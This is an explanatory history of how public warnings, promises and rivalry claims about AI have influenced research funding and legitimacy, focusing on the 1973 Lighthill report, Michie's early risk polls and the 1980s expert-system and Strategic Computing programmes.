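# How public claims about AI dangers have affected research funding and field legitimacy

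## What kinds of claim are at issue and how an effect could be shown

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has depended on outside money since the 1950s, at first mostly from governments and later from companies and investors as well. Over the same decades, researchers, executives and outside commentators have made public predictions about the technology, including warnings that machines will put millions of people out of work and that very capable systems could escape human control and kill everyone. People disagree about whether such warnings scare off investors, governments and students or attract them.

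The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2016), a Washington think tank, has steadily advocated the first belief. It gave its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for hostility to technology, to the scientists and public figures who had warned during 2015 that AI could doom humanity. Its president, Robert Atkinson, argued that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public and so erode support for research. Ten years later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly said on a podcast that talk of the end of the world was "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful (Gizmodo, *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*).

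Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, made the opposite case, arguing that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the species. Serazio, a professor of communication, allows that the danger may be real and the speakers sincere, but says the warning can work as advertising anyway. Richard Seymour went further in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), arguing that insiders who say their product might wipe out humanity are also saying that their work deserves unprecedented investment.

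Neither camp offers much evidence about budgets. Huang complained about lost investment after a boom that, by Gizmodo's figure, had added nearly $100 billion to his own fortune. The boom seems to weaken his claim, although investors might have spent even more without the warnings. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars went into AI after an open letter of March 2023 warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". But the sequence would look the same if the letter had made no difference or had held back an even larger sum.

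### Warnings, promises and rivalry claims

A warning is a public claim that AI could cause serious harm, anywhere from job losses to human extinction. In a very short warning published in 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Bareis 2026, *Ask Me Anything*).

A promise is a public claim that AI will soon be able to do something valuable. A famous example appears in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), a history of American AI. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

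A rivalry claim is a public claim that another country or company will gain a dangerous lead in AI unless money is spent. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that a Japanese computing project would make Japan "the dominant industrial power in the world" and that Americans needed a large project of their own.

Garvey calls this last kind of statement a threat, a word that makes it easy to confuse with a warning. People who accept a rivalry claim are afraid of not having the technology, and the obvious remedy is to build it faster, while people who accept a warning are afraid of the technology itself and may want to slow it down or fund work on making it safe. We can therefore learn rather little about the effects of fearing AI from evidence that fear of Japan raised money for AI in the 1980s.

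Actual statements often combine promise and warning. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that the transition to superintelligence was "perhaps the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". A promise can also become a warning when other people repeat it. Garvey argues that the early boasts about thinking machines fed a wave of anxiety over automation. Simon and Newell had meant to announce progress, but many Americans took the news to mean that they would lose their jobs. A bibliography from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists more than 800 publications on the effects of automation and related technology from 1956 to 1963.

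The two historical episodes that come up most often in arguments about AI funding are the Lighthill report of 1973, a critical review of AI for a British research council, and the collapse at the end of the 1980s of the market for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In both cases the main complaint was that AI did not do what its promoters had promised, and hardly anyone withdrew money because the machines were too dangerous. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on how this problem developed in the United States before the cuts of the early 1970s: researchers had promised their military funder too much, delivered less, and then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more".

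These cases still matter because people use them to predict what warnings will do. In Scroll.in's *Forget the hype and hysteria* (2019), Wim Naudé, a researcher on innovation, argued that extravagant hopes and fears about AI could together bring on another "AI winter", a period of reduced money and interest, as in the 1980s. But the same passage describes such a winter as following "a period of disappointment". People are disappointed when a promise is broken, not when a catastrophe fails to arrive, so the precedent supports the part of the prediction about hopes but not the part about fears. The memory of past winters is still influential, however. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, describes researchers in symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming with explicit rules, as still wary of those winters and the stalled funding that followed.

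The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with a Cambridge research centre, distinguishes the two mechanisms. Inflated hopes can create a bubble, and when it bursts the public loses confidence in the technology and its advocates. False fears are more likely to bring excessive regulation or stop people from adopting something useful. Some participants with experience of nuclear power thought public dread had also done some good, by helping to make safety part of the industry's culture. These are practitioners' recollections, so they show that the mechanism is plausible but not how large its effect was.

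### Four outcomes that can move separately

Much of the quarrel comes from treating "support for AI" as one quantity. It is at least four.

Capabilities money pays for work that makes AI systems able to do more. It includes company spending, venture capital, government research programmes and computing equipment. Safety money pays for work on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Funders define the two differently, and some count research on bias or surveillance as safety while others class it as AI ethics, so a funding total means little unless the definition behind it is given. Hiring covers who enters the field, who leaves, and which posts employers offer. Academic standing, or legitimacy, is acceptance as serious work, as seen in publications, university posts, prizes, curricula and what other researchers say.

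A single claim about AI danger can push hiring and safety funding in opposite directions. The AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng expressed both of the popular beliefs in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a 2023 letter to readers of The Batch. Ng reported that some high-school students had become apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause human extinction and did not want to be part of that. He also complained that nonprofits can raise funds to fight the same danger. These remarks don't contradict each other because they concern different outcomes.

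The March 2023 letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, which would have restrained capabilities research. It also called, as National Review noted with some suspicion, for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". If both requests had succeeded, the budget for safety research would have risen while the budget for capabilities research was held down, and the total might not have changed.

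The same distinction helps settle the argument over 2015. ITIF put the AI alarmists on its list of nominees that December. Three days later, Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that the year had brought major growth in funding and research on safe and beneficial AI. Both sides could have been right, because ITIF was worried about investment in AI generally and the reply concerned only a small part of it. Growth in that part therefore doesn't answer ITIF's worry.

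A public claim can also affect a field's funding and its standing differently, and this is true of promises as well as warnings. According to Garvey, Simon and Newell's predictions helped win generous support from ARPA, the Pentagon's new research agency, but they provoked the mathematician Richard Bellman to write, in the journal that had printed them, that they were "not scientific writing". The effect of a warning may also depend on who gives it. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traces how famous scientists and entrepreneurs came to present AI as a threat to human existence between 2014 and 2018, and questions how much they knew about AI. An interview with a famous physicist, for example, may draw a donor's attention to a subject while convincing specialists that it is not serious.

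### The sociology of expectations

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about the future affect the present. Much of its early work dealt with biotechnology, where companies had to raise money years before they had anything to sell. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) propose studying how people use forecasts in the present rather than whether the forecasts will come true. People may use them to raise money, to get others working towards the same goal or to manage uncertainty.

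The way promises attract funding is fairly easy to follow. *Why Tech Hype Is Rising* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes it in venture capital, where investors back many young companies in the hope that one will multiply in value tenfold or more. Founders therefore have reason to exaggerate. Bold claims raise a company's valuation, which attracts more capital, and other investors join for fear of missing out.

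It is less clear whether warnings work the same way. Tutton (2011) found in *Promising pessimism* that biotechnology firms set out pessimistic futures alongside optimistic ones when they described their prospects, so investors are at least used to reading both. But those pessimistic futures involved ordinary business risks, not extinction. Bareis studied the websites of six chatbot providers, statements by prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles from the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and concluded that apocalyptic language brought chatbots "maximum attention". The material shows how warnings and promises fed the same excitement. However, it contains no investment figures and no comparable product that was discussed without apocalyptic language, so it remains an assumption that the attention brought in money.

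Brown and Michael write that representations of the future must be kept apart from actual events and effects. They also caution that people tend to revise their memory of what they once expected to fit how things turned out. A funder who says in 2026 that a 2015 letter changed everything may be honest and still wrong, so a memo from 2015 is better evidence than the funder's recollection.

### Tests for an effect

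To credit or blame a public claim for a decision, one needs to know whether the claim came before the decision itself and not just before its announcement, whether the decision-makers' own documents mention the claim, what else changed in the same period, and what would probably have happened without the claim.

Simon and Newell's predictions show why the third of these is hard. ARPA was created in 1958, just after they made them, and soon funded AI on a scale the field had not known. Garvey treats the predictions as having induced this funding. But the American government set up ARPA in response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957, and gave it a broad brief to fund new technology. Some of that money might well have reached computer scientists even if they had promised nothing about chess.

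A public warning can have much less effect on funding than reports suggest. Suppose that prominent scientists publish a letter in June warning of danger from AI, and that in October a national research council announces 12 million pounds for AI safety research. Newspapers then report that the letter secured the money.

The council's minutes show that its board had already set aside 10 million for the programme in March. The letter cannot have caused that part, and if its writers had been making the same case to the board in private, the cause would be those conversations. Of the remaining 2 million, one million came from a general budget increase. In August the government raised the council's whole budget by a tenth, and the council gave every programme the same increase. The last million went to a single project, and here the letter is listed in the minutes as a reason. But reviewers had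 ranked the project before June, and in past years the council had funded six in ten projects with that rank, so the expected spending on it without the letter was 0.6 million. The best estimate of the letter's effect is therefore 0.4 million pounds, one thirtieth of the figure in the newspapers.

Each step rests on a judgement that someone could dispute. Officials sometimes cite a famous letter to justify what they already wanted to do, so a mention in the minutes is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Officials may also be influenced by a letter without recording it. Quoting a statement in public is even weaker evidence. Bareis notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech in September 2023. This shows that the statement had reached the top of the Commission, but not that it affected the Commission's budget.

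The opposite mistake is to miss an effect because funding did not rise. Suppose instead that the council had cut all its other programmes by a fifth that year but, because of the letter, left AI safety at 10 million pounds. The letter would then have saved AI safety research from a cut of 2 million pounds.

Hiring decisions and changes in a field's standing seldom leave written records. Ng gives no count of the worried students. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, quoted in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), speaks only of "a small proportion" of high-school students who are depressed by what they have read about AI. Neither source covers what those students went on to study, or how many others chose the field because they had heard it was dangerous and wanted to help. To find out, a researcher would have to compare students who had encountered the warnings with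 similar students who had not, and follow both groups long enough to see what jobs they took.

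## How a critical review redirected public money: the Lighthill report

People who argue that AI researchers can lose funding through their own public claims usually begin with Britain in 1973. The Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill had reviewed the field for the Science Research Council, then the main public funder of British university science, and concluded that the field's central research was failing. In the usual account, researchers had promised thinking machines, Lighthill showed that they had not delivered them, the council stopped funding the work, and other countries followed in what many writers now call the first AI winter. Historians have been able to check much of this account because Lighthill's papers survive at University College London and those of his chief opponent at the British Library.

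### The council's doubts about Edinburgh

According to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024), Edinburgh was one of the few places in the world where people worked seriously on AI in the 1960s, alongside Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon. Its Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception opened in 1966 on a large grant from the council, held by three men. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, wanted to find out how to build intelligent robots. The psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins had come from Cambridge to study the human mind with computers.

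The arrangement soon broke down. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, and Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, describes growing friction among those who stayed over administrative chores and access to computers. The university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. Edinburgh was also pressing the council to buy a PDP-10, the expensive American computer that most American AI researchers used. By then the council was worried that British AI research was not producing the promised results.

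Brian Flowers, who headed the council, wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971, and Lighthill agreed to review the field. Lighthill was an authority on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, and the council said it wanted an outsider's unbiased view. However, Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?*, a study based on the surviving letters, that the council had steered this apparently independent report at the outset.

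Lighthill spent about two months reading and corresponding, and charged £491.40 for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day. In the report he thanked about fifty people, including the American pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, but Michie complained afterwards that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work but never asked for their opinions. Flowers had the report by the end of March 1972, and the council published it with several replies early in 1973 (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973).

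Lighthill removed all his specific comments on British research from the published version. The public therefore read a survey of the field worldwide, with no costed recommendations and no explicit verdict on Edinburgh, although everyone involved could see what the argument implied.

### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered attempts to replace people with machines for particular purposes, such as reading print, translating languages or assembling products. Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, covered models of the brain and mind that scientists could compare with experimental data. He thought both had clear aims and had made respectable if disappointing progress.

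Category B lay between them. Lighthill said the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" to mean any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, so the category included chess programs and simulated conversations as well as mechanical arms that stacked blocks. Its defenders justified this work mainly as a source of ideas for the other two categories. Lighthill accepted that as the right test and argued that the work failed it.

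His main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that searches for a solution by trying possibilities, with *n* options at each of *r* steps, has *n*<sup>*r*</sup> paths to search. Ten options at each step give a million paths after six steps and a trillion after twelve, so faster computers help little. Lighthill observed that the programs that got around this problem did so because people had built in detailed knowledge of one kind of task. DENDRAL, an American program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory readings, worked well because its designers had supplied a great deal of chemistry. The best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player, and even that depended on a scoring formula that people had written. A general method of intelligence, which category B was supposed to supply to A and C, seemed to him as remote as ever.

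Lighthill expected AI research to split over the next 25 years. Automation research would join engineering, brain modelling would join biology and psychology, and the work in between would lose prestige and then funding.

Lighthill wrote that publicists' claims had gone beyond what even most AI researchers expected, and that the failure of those claims had embarrassed the field. He also reported that in 1972 respected scientists were still writing to him about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines that surpassed human intelligence by 2000. He said people should judge such forecasts by how earlier ones had turned out.

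Agar nevertheless thinks the criticism stemmed from Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory. According to an obituary that Agar cites, in the early 1950s he waited sixteen months to publish a pioneering paper on the noise made by moving air so that he could rewrite it in a form engine designers would understand. Given this preference for practical work, he would probably not have admired a machine that stacked toy blocks, whatever its builders had promised.

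The report gives Agar's reading some support. Lighthill placed machine translation in category A and called its failures the most notorious of all, yet he still approved of the category because its aims were practical and engineers could judge the results. This suggests that he was not simply punishing hype. But he also said that people had voiced even greater expectations for category B, and that this might explain why the discouragement there went deeper. The failed predictions probably made his case more persuasive to the council, but much of it did not depend on them.

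### What the other scientists replied

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the main defence. He proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to discover what kinds of mechanism could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not an animal or a factory used them. He thought most of the useful ideas, including the programming languages that all three categories relied on, had come from this research and spread to the other two. He also thought the wild forecasts were irrelevant to the value of what researchers had found. He said it would have been remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched in 25 years what evolution had taken a million years to produce.

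But Sutherland conceded that Britain had little first-class basic AI research and that much of the country's work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million straight away. Instead, he recommended that the council send young researchers to the United States, buy a PDP-10, and provide five to seven years of support to any individual capable of a real contribution.

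Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory largely agreed with Lighthill. He argued that many techniques credited to AI were older or came from elsewhere. He called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities, too vague for any funder to have a policy on. He thought it would be disastrous either to refuse support for AI or to give it privileged access to money.

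Longuet-Higgins, who still worked at Edinburgh, also sided with Lighthill. He thought AI's main scientific value was what it could reveal about human thought, and in this reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for this work. His only substantial objection was that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. He also had some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic research.

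Michie compared his robots to wind tunnels, which aeronautical engineers build to test theories of airflow. Nobody calls "building wind tunnels" a science or asks whether it forms a bridge between aircraft and birds. He said robots had the same role in testing a general theory of intelligence. He also pointed out that a panel of computing professionals had just advised the same council to give the field special encouragement. He complained that the three categories were misleading, though he had drawn a very similar map for the council in the mid-1960s, with a question mark on the bridge. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from that map, directly or indirectly.

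The argument soon spread beyond the printed replies. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson and ten other researchers at American institutions wrote to Flowers, and in June Lighthill debated Michie, Gregory and McCarthy at the Royal Institution in London for BBC television. McCarthy, who had helped found the field and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, then set out his objections in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He wrote that Lighthill's three categories left out what AI researchers mainly did or should do, which was to study the structure of information and problem solving for its own sake. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work consisted of finding ways to reduce it.

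McCarthy also criticized his own side, complaining that researchers would get a computer to do something new and publish the fact without explaining how the program worked. Some who invented general schemes of intelligence had predicted in print what computers would achieve by certain dates, and he wished they would express their hopes more cautiously. He himself had bet £250 that chess programs would get past the amateur level by 1978.

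Both sides thus admitted that people had promised too much, but they disagreed about whether a funder could learn anything about the research from that. The report's two supporters, Needham and Longuet-Higgins, hardly mentioned broken predictions. Needham thought the field had no clear identity, and Longuet-Higgins valued it for a different purpose than Michie did.

### What happened to the money

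Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly as a result of the report, and Williams and colleagues call the following years "a lean time". Neither account gives a total for the council's AI grants in any year before or after 1973, so we cannot tell from them how large the cut was, or how much of the money went to categories A and C instead.

In 1974 the University of Edinburgh completed a reorganisation that created a Department of Artificial Intelligence under the logician Bernard Meltzer and put Michie in a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex the same year. Williams and colleagues report that the new department had only four academic staff by 1979.

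Money was evidently tighter, but a good deal of important research continued, including the kind Lighthill had singled out. Edinburgh's second robot, Freddy II, which could pick the parts of a toy out of a heap and put them together, dates from 1973 to 1976. By 1977 researchers there had produced a compiler for the logic programming language Prolog that ran on the DECsystem-10, the new name for the PDP-10 that Michie had wanted. Geoffrey Hinton, later famous for his work on neural networks, finished his doctorate at Edinburgh that year under Longuet-Higgins's supervision.

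It is also hard to say how much of the contraction the report caused. The department's quarrels and the council's reluctance to pay for American computers both predated it. Even Sutherland, who wanted more basic research, had advised against an immediate large investment. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), writes that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing support from Michie's laboratory. That goes further than the "preliminary steer" Agar describes. If Haigh is right, the report largely served to carry out a decision officials already favoured.

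Still, the council's computing panel had recommended special encouragement for AI, and if Lighthill had agreed, Flowers would have found it awkward to refuse. The report probably prevented an expansion of British AI that was at least possible in 1972, and made it much easier to isolate Michie. According to a catalogue note on the published report, confidence in AI collapsed among British academics and funders and did not recover for almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came in September 1982.

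### Whether there was a first AI winter

Some accounts go further and claim that Lighthill's criticism spread to the United States and helped bring on an international AI winter from about 1974 to 1980. Haigh thinks this story comes more from online summaries, including Wikipedia's, than from historical research.

American money for AI had come mainly from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which in the 1960s supported a few well-connected laboratories without formal competition and without asking for specific results. During the Vietnam War, many people feared that the military was gaining too much power over university research. Congress responded by forbidding ARPA to fund work that did not directly relate to military needs, which ended this open-ended support. Haigh dates the law to 1973, but Congress had already imposed a similar restriction on the whole Defense Department in the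 Mansfield Amendment of late 1969, before Lighthill's review was commissioned. Because the rule applied to every science, an AI laboratory could lose money under it even if its researchers had never made extravagant promises.

An earlier critical review did hurt its field in the United States. In 1966 the ALPAC committee, backed by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported that machine translation research had produced little of use, and American funding for it largely ended.

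To find out whether the whole field shrank in the 1970s, Haigh looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. It then grew by roughly 23 per cent a year, reaching 3,500 members by mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the AI winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by the end of that period one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

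Other evidence is consistent with the membership figures. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the decade. In 1979 American researchers founded an independent national association.

Joining a society costs little, and people may join out of curiosity about a field in which nobody will pay them to work. SIGART's membership growth therefore doesn't rule out a fall in research money, and it is very weak evidence about Britain. Haigh accepts that the few laboratories with large ARPA contracts may have suffered. The people who gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs came from those laboratories, he adds, which would explain why AI researchers remember a general winter. The evidence is good enough to reject a broad collapse of interest in AI, but it doesn't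 rule out a serious contraction in Britain and some painful years at MIT and Stanford.

### What part danger played

Danger was not among Lighthill's reasons for recommending against robots. He mentioned Frankenstein only while wondering whether scientists built robots to satisfy an old public fascination. When his correspondents told him that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000, he doubted the forecast and did not ask what would happen to people if it came true.

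The published symposium contains one clear warning, in the last sentence of Longuet-Higgins's reply. He feared that if advanced automation developed without regard to cognitive science, the results were likely to "inflict multiple injuries on human society". Advanced automation was category A, which Lighthill wanted the council to support. If the council had let this warning guide its spending, it would have been more cautious about category A, and the warning would not have hurt funding for Michie's robots.

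Michie was more interested in the dangers of AI than almost anyone else in the Lighthill affair. In June 1972 he brought ten men, nearly all of them AI researchers, to a villa on Lake Como for a conference that the Rockefeller Foundation paid for and hosted. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives. The participants listed as dangers a loss of control over systems too complex to understand, computer aids for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. They signed a cautious statement that the technology needed more time to develop, but did not commit to further work on the subject.

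Michie also gave a questionnaire to the participants and later to 67 British and American computer scientists. He published the results of the wider poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Nature, 23 February 1973). About half of those who answered thought the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines was negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Asked when human-level machines would arrive, respondents divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, according to a summary by AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI. Most also expected success to enrich human culture.

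Michie did not explain how he had chosen the 67 or how many had answered the takeover question, so the poll is not a precise measure of opinion in the field. But it shows that a sizeable share of the researchers he reached were willing to call the risk substantial when the British branch of their field was in trouble. In the same article he warned that city dwellers might come to depend for electricity, policing and banking on automated networks that nobody could fully understand or control. His remedies included ways of auditing programs and research on programs that could understand other programs. The second remedy was AI research, so he was treating the danger partly as a reason to fund more of it.

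These warnings came too late to shape Lighthill's conclusions, because he submitted his report in March 1972, before the conference and long before the article. They could still have influenced what the council did in 1973 and 1974. But none of the replies to Lighthill cited danger as a reason to cut funding, and the complaints about Edinburgh that Agar and Bushell describe concerned results, costs and personalities.

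Powell found signs that the threat to funding, in turn, affected how researchers talked about danger. In April 1971 Michie had told the Rockefeller Foundation that the conference would cover only threats: unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's sense of their own intellectual worth. Its working title referred to the "social responsibility" of AI researchers. By the time it took place, this had become "social implications", and the participants gave about as much space to benefits as to risks. Lighthill had carried out his inquiry in between, and Michie knew that the report would threaten his grants.

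Powell suggests that this pressure might have caused the change. The dates fit, but she quotes no letter in which Michie gives this reason, and she notes that many scientists were looking for industrial uses for their work at the time as government support for basic research declined. Even so, it is a plausible example of researchers softening a warning to defend their budget, an effect that is easy to overlook if one studies only how warnings affect funding.

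The warnings also raised little money for studying the dangers. The foundation had supported the 1972 meeting, and one of the experts it consulted, the scientist Jacob Bronowski, had thought the subject well worth supporting. Afterwards Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the social implications of AI. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker who had attended the conference as its lay member, told him that the others seemed unenthusiastic about the idea. Michie tried to hold another meeting on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. His colleagues' indifference seems to have hindered him as much as the lack of money.

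### The second review, in 1982

Michie continued to complain into the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research again, and their recommendations included a significant increase in Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had endorsed Lighthill's report in 1973, and Lighthill had named both reviewers among the people who had helped him.

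In November 1982 Lighthill wrote to John Kingman, the council's new head, that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". This account was flattering, since the department had been down to four academic staff three years earlier. Its staff grew rapidly soon after the letter, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to the Alvey programme of 1983, the government's response to Japan's computing project. Lighthill's views on the purpose of research had changed very little. He objected to people who wanted AI to dabble in the prospering neurosciences at the expense of struggling British industry.

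## How fear of a rival raised money: expert systems in the 1980s

In October 1981 the Japanese government presented Fifth Generation Computer Systems, a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer that would reason and handle ordinary language. Over the next few years the United States, Britain and the European Community all started large computing programmes that included AI, and their backers often argued that Japan would otherwise take the lead. The decade is therefore a good test of whether claims about a rival can raise money for AI. It also allows a comparison with warnings about AI itself, because a group of American computer scientists was warning at the same time that military AI would put weapons under the control of unreliable machines.

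### What an expert system did

The boom centred on expert systems, whose builders wrote down a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then do this". In a system for selling computers, a rule might be "if an order includes a disk drive but no controller to run it, then add a controller". A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules that fitted the facts of a case, added the results to those facts, and repeated this until it reached an answer.

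*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, describes how people built expert systems. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, drafted rules and tried them on test cases. When the system got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the mistake and asked the specialists what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the approach's leading promoter, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions.

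The best-known commercial example was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used for its VAX computers. DEC built these machines to order, so someone had to choose parts that met each customer's requirements and worked together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed XCON to do this, at first with 480 rules. DEC reported that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. That is the company's own figure, but a large saving is plausible because the job was narrow and repetitive, and mistakes were expensive.

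Other companies wanted the same thing. Investors backed start-ups that sold expert-system software, and Feigenbaum co-founded three companies. One founder recalled that a new firm seemed to appear every week.

### Feigenbaum's campaign

Garvey thinks this commercial excitement only partly explains the boom. In his account, AI researchers' promises no longer persuaded funders after the funding cuts of the early 1970s, so Feigenbaum needed a different argument, and he found one in Japan. Japanese exports of cars and electronics already worried American politicians and executives, and Japan's planners had loosely based their new project on Feigenbaum's own expert systems.

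The planners had also consulted Feigenbaum. In an invited speech at the Tokyo conference in 1981, he praised the project and called for more international cooperation. As soon as he returned home, he began touring American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project. In their 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was replacing raw materials as the source of national wealth, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had to dominate the computer industry. They warned that the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

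Garvey considers the danger largely imaginary, since the Fifth Generation project was the first of Japan's national computing projects to focus on basic research and had no plans for commercial products. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was also skeptical at the time. In his review of the book, he noted that Simon and Newell had said in 1958 that nearly the same abilities were close at hand, and he saw little reason why Japan should achieve in ten years what American laboratories had failed to achieve in 25. Still, people had some reason to be afraid. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within about a decade, and many people assumed that AI would be next.

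### What the programmes cost

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme of that name at DARPA (formerly ARPA), is the main source for the American side. The British programme was named after John Alvey, the telecommunications executive who led the inquiry behind it. Georghiou, a Manchester researcher, helped to evaluate the programme from 1983 to 1990. American companies formed their own joint venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

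| Programme | Sum | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | $500 million | ten years | Garvey |
| Strategic Computing (US) | about $1 billion | 1983–1993 | Roland and Shiman |
| Alvey (UK) | £350 million | from 1983 | Georghiou |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | $1.5 billion | five years | Garvey |
| MCC (US companies) | $300 million | eight years from 1983 | Roland and Shiman |

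Other sources give some of these figures differently. DARPA's plan of October 1983 put Strategic Computing at about $600 million, but that was for a first phase, while the $1 billion covers the whole decade. Garvey gives Alvey's budget as $500 million, which is close to £350 million at the 1983 exchange rate of roughly $1.50 to the pound.

It is harder to establish how much MCC spent and who funded it. Haigh writes that it gave more than $500 million to a single project, Cyc, which tried to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. That is more than Roland and Shiman report for the entire consortium. But they also put MCC's 1985 research budget at almost $70 million, and eight years at that rate would have cost more than $500 million. Haigh's figure may therefore cover all of MCC's work, not just Cyc. He also describes the consortium as government-sponsored,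 whereas Roland and Shiman describe companies that paid to join and were wary of taking government money. Congress helped them mainly through a 1984 law that reduced the damages they could face in antitrust cases over joint research.

All of these sums include money for work other than AI. Alvey also funded software engineering and chip manufacture, Strategic Computing funded chips and faster computers, and MCC funded chip packaging and computer-aided design.

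### Who decided, and what they cited

Strategic Computing began with Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Kahn believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university laboratories short of money. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was presenting its project. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, he asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years and justified the amount by citing competition with Japan.

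In the next draft, from May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival. The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "certain critical problems in defense". The stated reason kept changing while much of the proposed research stayed the same, which suggests Kahn wanted the programme whichever rival he cited.

Cooper did not believe the Japanese project was a serious threat. He and Kahn went to Japan to see it for themselves and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. But Cooper had to get the money from Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman, and said he had used the argument unabashedly in private conversations with members of both houses.

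This recollection dates from years later, but it does not flatter Cooper, and evidence from the time supports it. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the Reagan administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Cooper was asking for $50 million to start the programme, and Battista recommended substantially more. Feigenbaum testified to another House committee and recommended DARPA as one of the agencies that could respond. President Reagan signed the law that funded the programme on 8 December 1983.

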